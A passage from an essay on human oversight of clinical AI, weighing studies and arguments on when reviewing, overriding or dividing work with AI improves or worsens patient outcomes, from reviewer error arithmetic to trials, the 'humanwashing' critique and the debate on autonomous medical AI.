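Now suppose that reviewers check all 1,000 outputs, catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct outputs. If the system makes 50 errors, the reviewers miss 20 and wrongly override 19 correct outputs, which reduces the number of errors to 39. If a better version makes only 10 errors, the same reviewers miss 4 and wrongly override about 20 correct outputs. Their review then more than doubles the number of errors, to about 24.

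If they instead check only 100 flagged cases that contain 8 of the 10 errors, they miss about 3 of those errors and make about 2 correct results wrong. The 2 errors outside the flagged group also remain, so the total is about 7 errors.

The table also includes clinicians working alone and a random selection of cases. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the flagged cases always contain 80% of the system's errors and that each review takes three minutes.

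| Arrangement | Final errors, system makes 50 | Final errors, system makes 10 | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 100 | 100 | – |
| System alone | 50 | 10 | None |
| Review of every case | 39 | 24 | 50 hours |
| Review of 100 flagged cases | 27 | 7 | 5 hours |
| Review of 100 random cases | 49 | 11 | 5 hours |

The value of review therefore depends on how accurate the system is and which cases people review. With these reviewers, checking every case reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than 3.2% of cases. This threshold comes from the earlier rule for when to review, ignoring the cost of staff time. The choice of cases matters even more when staff time is included. For the weaker system, reviewing every case takes about four and a half hours per error removed, while reviewing flagged cases takes 13 minutes.

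The right-hand column of errors also shows that a comparison with unaided clinicians can miss cases where the system would do better alone. A study of the better system with full review would find that errors fell from 100 to 24, but it would not show that the system alone would have made 10.

The totals treat all errors as equally harmful. Full review of the better system prevents 6 errors and introduces about 20, so it could still be worthwhile if each prevented error were more than 3.3 times as harmful as each new one. A missed deterioration might well be that much more harmful than an unnecessary visit. Reviewers may also object less often as errors become rarer, in which case they would introduce fewer errors but also catch fewer.

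### Experiments on people, AI and both together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the combination. The table gives the difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the combination performed better.

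| Combination compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people beat AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI beat people | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |

In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite work by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for several tasks. People alone classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People alone correctly told fake hotel reviews from real ones 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two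 together 69%. On the hotel reviews, the AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but giving people the final say lowered accuracy by 4 points compared with the AI alone.

These experiments used AI that is now outdated, and many of the participants were students or online workers. The pattern still matters because, as models improve, AI is likely to outperform people at more clinical tasks.

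In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the design of the experiments explains part of the poor average result for human–AI combinations. They re-examined the 74 papers behind that average and found that the typical participant had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with that feedback. The estimate for the combination against the better of the human or the AI alone was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, though neither differed clearly from zero. The contrast was larger where the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

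Berger and colleagues' finding gives hospitals another reason to link scores to outcomes. The ward could tell each nurse the next day which cancelled alerts had been true. But Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning, and early treatment on a ward can make a true alert look false.

Clinical studies have had similar results to the wider experiments. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues (a different Liu from the one cited on medical device software). AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

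### Newer results on test cases

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases. A customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case, then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. The trial used the same cases and scoring as an earlier one by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which physicians used ordinary GPT-4. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) gives the earlier trial's scores for GPT-4 alone and for physicians using it.

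Two other studies scored written work. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared treatment decisions for five cases. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* asked 30 health professionals to rate the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Both |
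|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, customised model (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 82% to 85% |
| Diagnosis, ordinary model (Goh, Gallo and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine, total score | 29.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| End-of-life explanations, share rated 4 or higher | 65% | 53% | 85% |

Physicians' unaided scores were almost identical in the two trials, but the customised model helped them far more than the ordinary one had. Design can therefore recover much of the value that people lose by using a good model badly. But physicians with the customised model did not score significantly better or worse than the model alone. These diagnostic scores do not support the conclusion of *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that a well-structured collaboration outperforms both physicians and machines.

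The order of work affected the AI as well as the physicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% when the AI had gone first. A list that repeats the physician's diagnoses is a poor check on the physician's mistakes. When physicians answered first, seeing the AI's view raised their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

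In the table, physicians and AI together clearly outperformed either alone only on the end-of-life explanations. The physicians' own texts were at least as good as the AI's, and writing is open-ended work, the two conditions under which Vaccaro and colleagues found the most favourable results. In g-AMIE, by contrast, physicians' edits to stronger AI drafts worsened more diagnoses than they improved. The end-of-life ratings come from invented scenarios at one centre and don't show whether families understood the explanations.

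Small studies often can't settle whether a physician using AI does better than the AI alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the odds of success were 1.24 times as high for physicians using AI as for the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 3.44). With an interval this wide, adding the physician could have greatly improved the results or made them much worse.

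People can also lose the benefit of a good system by giving it too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUC than 78% of them, yet using it did not improve their performance on average. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's prediction was confident, and it did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

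### Real care

The strongest new evidence on a language model in real care comes from a randomized trial at 16 Penda Health clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave the AI Consult tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed both groups' patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

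Clinicians with the tool did write better notes, with 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The first premise therefore holds for the notes, but it remains unproven for patients.

For the trial, physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red warning. They rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the reviewers considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%. Most of the unjustified choices must therefore have involved good advice that the clinician ignored or followed only in part. Control requires freedom to reject advice, but clinicians here often used that freedom badly, which counts against the third premise.

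The results for time and cost were more encouraging. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. In Penda's earlier study, visits with the tool were more than three minutes longer. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. These figures exclude the cost of building and running the software around the model.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The number of scans rose by 16%, and the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Reading speed stayed stable and patient mortality did not change. These results are consistent with the software increasing capacity without harming patients, although the hospitals did not assign it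 at random and mortality is an imprecise measure of reading errors.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when it was right or stopped checking, and the override rate alone doesn't show which. Some radiologists rejected half of its positive findings while others accepted nearly all, so a patient's result could depend on who was working. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, both the radiologist and the software found no clot on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may have dissolved other clots before the follow-up scan.

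Neither study let the AI act alone, so neither can show whether the clinicians' control reduced its value. Most hospitals could not lawfully test an AI acting alone on patients. In real care, the first premise has growing support, but the conclusion of the argument has hardly been tested directly.

### High automation with high control

Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, has argued since 2020 that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a good design can have a lot of both. The older view put them on one scale, where more automation meant less human control. A patient-controlled pain pump combines the two. The doctor sets a limit, the patient decides when to press the button, and the pump measures each dose and keeps within the limit.

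The review of 100 flagged cases also combines automation with human control. The system handles 900 cases without help, people decide the rest, and the errors fall from 10 to 7. A doctor who can switch off the ward's model also has a great deal of control without checking any alerts. Shneiderman is right that human control and automation can coexist, but they will not necessarily do so. Full review gives people more control over individual outputs, but in the example it leaves 24 errors. The result therefore depends largely on whether people control every output, selected outputs or the conditions under which the system runs.

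### Oversight as reassurance

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green criticised laws that require people to oversee government algorithms, because he found little evidence that people can do this effectively. He argued that the requirement makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies blame the overseer when an algorithm causes harm, a pattern known as the moral crumple zone. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

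Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the charge to industry and research. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims that companies make to look greener than they are. They argue that the phrase misleads partly because it has two meanings. Someone whose colleagues keep them in the loop receives information and usually doesn't have to act, while a person in a control loop sends instructions back to the machine. A vendor can therefore offer a system that only keeps a person informed and let buyers imagine that the person controls it. Wilson and colleagues also reject Shneiderman's proposal to put computers in the loop and people at the centre, because it keeps a metaphor that they think doesn't fit decisions. They want anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for that effect.

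This criticism is strongest where the mere presence of a person brings a legal benefit, as with the American exemption for software that a clinician can check. It is weaker against Article 14, which adds oversight to the requirements for accuracy and sound data. A hospital that has measured how often its reviewers catch the AI's errors and how often they wrongly override it can also answer Wilson and colleagues' question. Baum and Laux offer clearer terms for the answer, calling a person in the loop a "gate" and a person on the loop a "switch".

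Wilson and colleagues go too far when they read the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as a sign that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses relative to the AI alone. Compared with people alone, combinations of people and AI gained more when the AI was better than the people. In the 1,000 cases, too, improving the system cuts the errors left after full review from 39 to 24, although review wastes much of the improvement.

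### Separate roles and narrow autonomy

If people often make a stronger system's decisions worse, one answer is to have people and AI decide different cases. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases in which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. Vaccaro and colleagues also favour giving the AI only the parts of a task that it does better, though just three of their experiments assigned separate parts in advance. The average gain in those three over the better of people or AI was 0.22, which was not significant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that people have repeatedly made a stronger AI's decisions worse unless someone designed the collaboration deliberately.

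Dividing the work between the AI and human readers saves the most time, but it removes the reader who might notice an error the AI made with high confidence. This approach therefore needs the random checks and the limits on missed disease described for screening.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and three co-authors go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026. They expect AI alone to outperform both physicians and physicians with AI at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They think it could be ready for some clinical work by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They expect physicians to worsen the AI's results because experts tend to distrust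 algorithms and physicians lose skill as they rely on AI.

Some of the evidence for autonomy is striking. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under physicians. The insulin trial is the better argument for autonomy because the task was narrow and the result mattered to patients.

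Most of the remaining evidence comes from written or simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges. In one comparison, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. epocrates notes that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. The essay also sets aside a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, because most of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is fair, but the essay's own case against human review relies on Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, which end in June 2023. The comparison with chess, where AI alone had overtaken human–AI teams by 2017, is also weak, because doctors often lack the complete information and quick feedback available to a chess program. Two of the essay's four co-authors have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs the AI clinic company Curai Health and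 Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

The American Medical Association rejected the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Ranji gave a more substantial reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Decades of work on hospital quality have shown that better scores on measurable steps do not always lead to healthier patients, and Ranji cites the Kenyan trial as a recent example. The point applies equally to clinicians who use AI, since the trial compared clinical officers with and without the tool.

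Autonomous clinical AI also needs rules that don't yet exist. Payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and liability law is based on a clinician being in charge. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports Emanuel's view that denying AI's wider role only delays discussion of how to use and pay for it.

European critics think the AI Act already does patients too much harm. ICT&Health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* (2026) objects that the Act requires human oversight even where AI may outperform people. It reports that OpenEvidence, a tool that 42% of American physicians reportedly use, has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026 because the company says it cannot realistically meet the Act's demands. The fourth premise leaves out the harm of losing a useful tool altogether. But Article 14 permits on-the-loop oversight, so a system can act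 alone within limits. Oversight is also only part of the burden the article describes, along with documentation, liability and missing standards.

### Reasons for control besides accuracy

Omeljančiuk and colleagues defend human control with an argument that would hold even if AI became more accurate than any doctor. They draw on the philosopher of medicine Edmund Pellegrino, who held that a clinician must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two, but the third depends on what the patient values. A model might correctly predict that an operation would give an 88-year-old another year of life, and the patient might still prefer to go home.

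Consent is one reason to have a person answer that question, because the patient needs someone to explain the options and adapt the plan to the patient's answer. Accountability is another, because a doctor can give reasons for a decision and answer for it, while *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists the inability to bear responsibility among AI's weaknesses. Omeljančiuk and colleagues add trust, by which they mean putting oneself in the care of someone who has committed to help. In their view, the duty to use an accurate tool is only a duty to consult it, and the doctor must still judge whether its advice suits the patient.

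Supporters of autonomous AI can reply that many clinical tasks, such as reading a normal mammogram or renewing an unchanged prescription, rarely raise questions about what makes a good life. Patients can also consent to automated care if someone tells them what it is, and a person without a regular doctor may reasonably prefer it to no care. A clinician who signs outputs without the time or information to judge them can take the blame but can't give reasons for them. A company or hospital that takes responsibility for the system might be better able to answer for it.

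Human judgment is also less independent than it would have to be for the argument to hold. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that clinicians wrongly accept their own first view in 5% to 30% of decisions because the AI agrees with it. The clinician then has authority over the decision but has not really examined it.

The case for involving a person is therefore strongest when the patient and doctor choose the aims of treatment, and weakest when a nurse repeatedly rechecks large numbers of risk scores. A doctor can discuss those aims, explain the plan and answer for it without approving every calculation behind it. Some hospitals may still want a person to approve every output to support trust or accountability, even where this lowers accuracy. That choice is legitimate, but with the better system it adds about 14 errors across the 1,000 cases, and the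 patients affected should be told.
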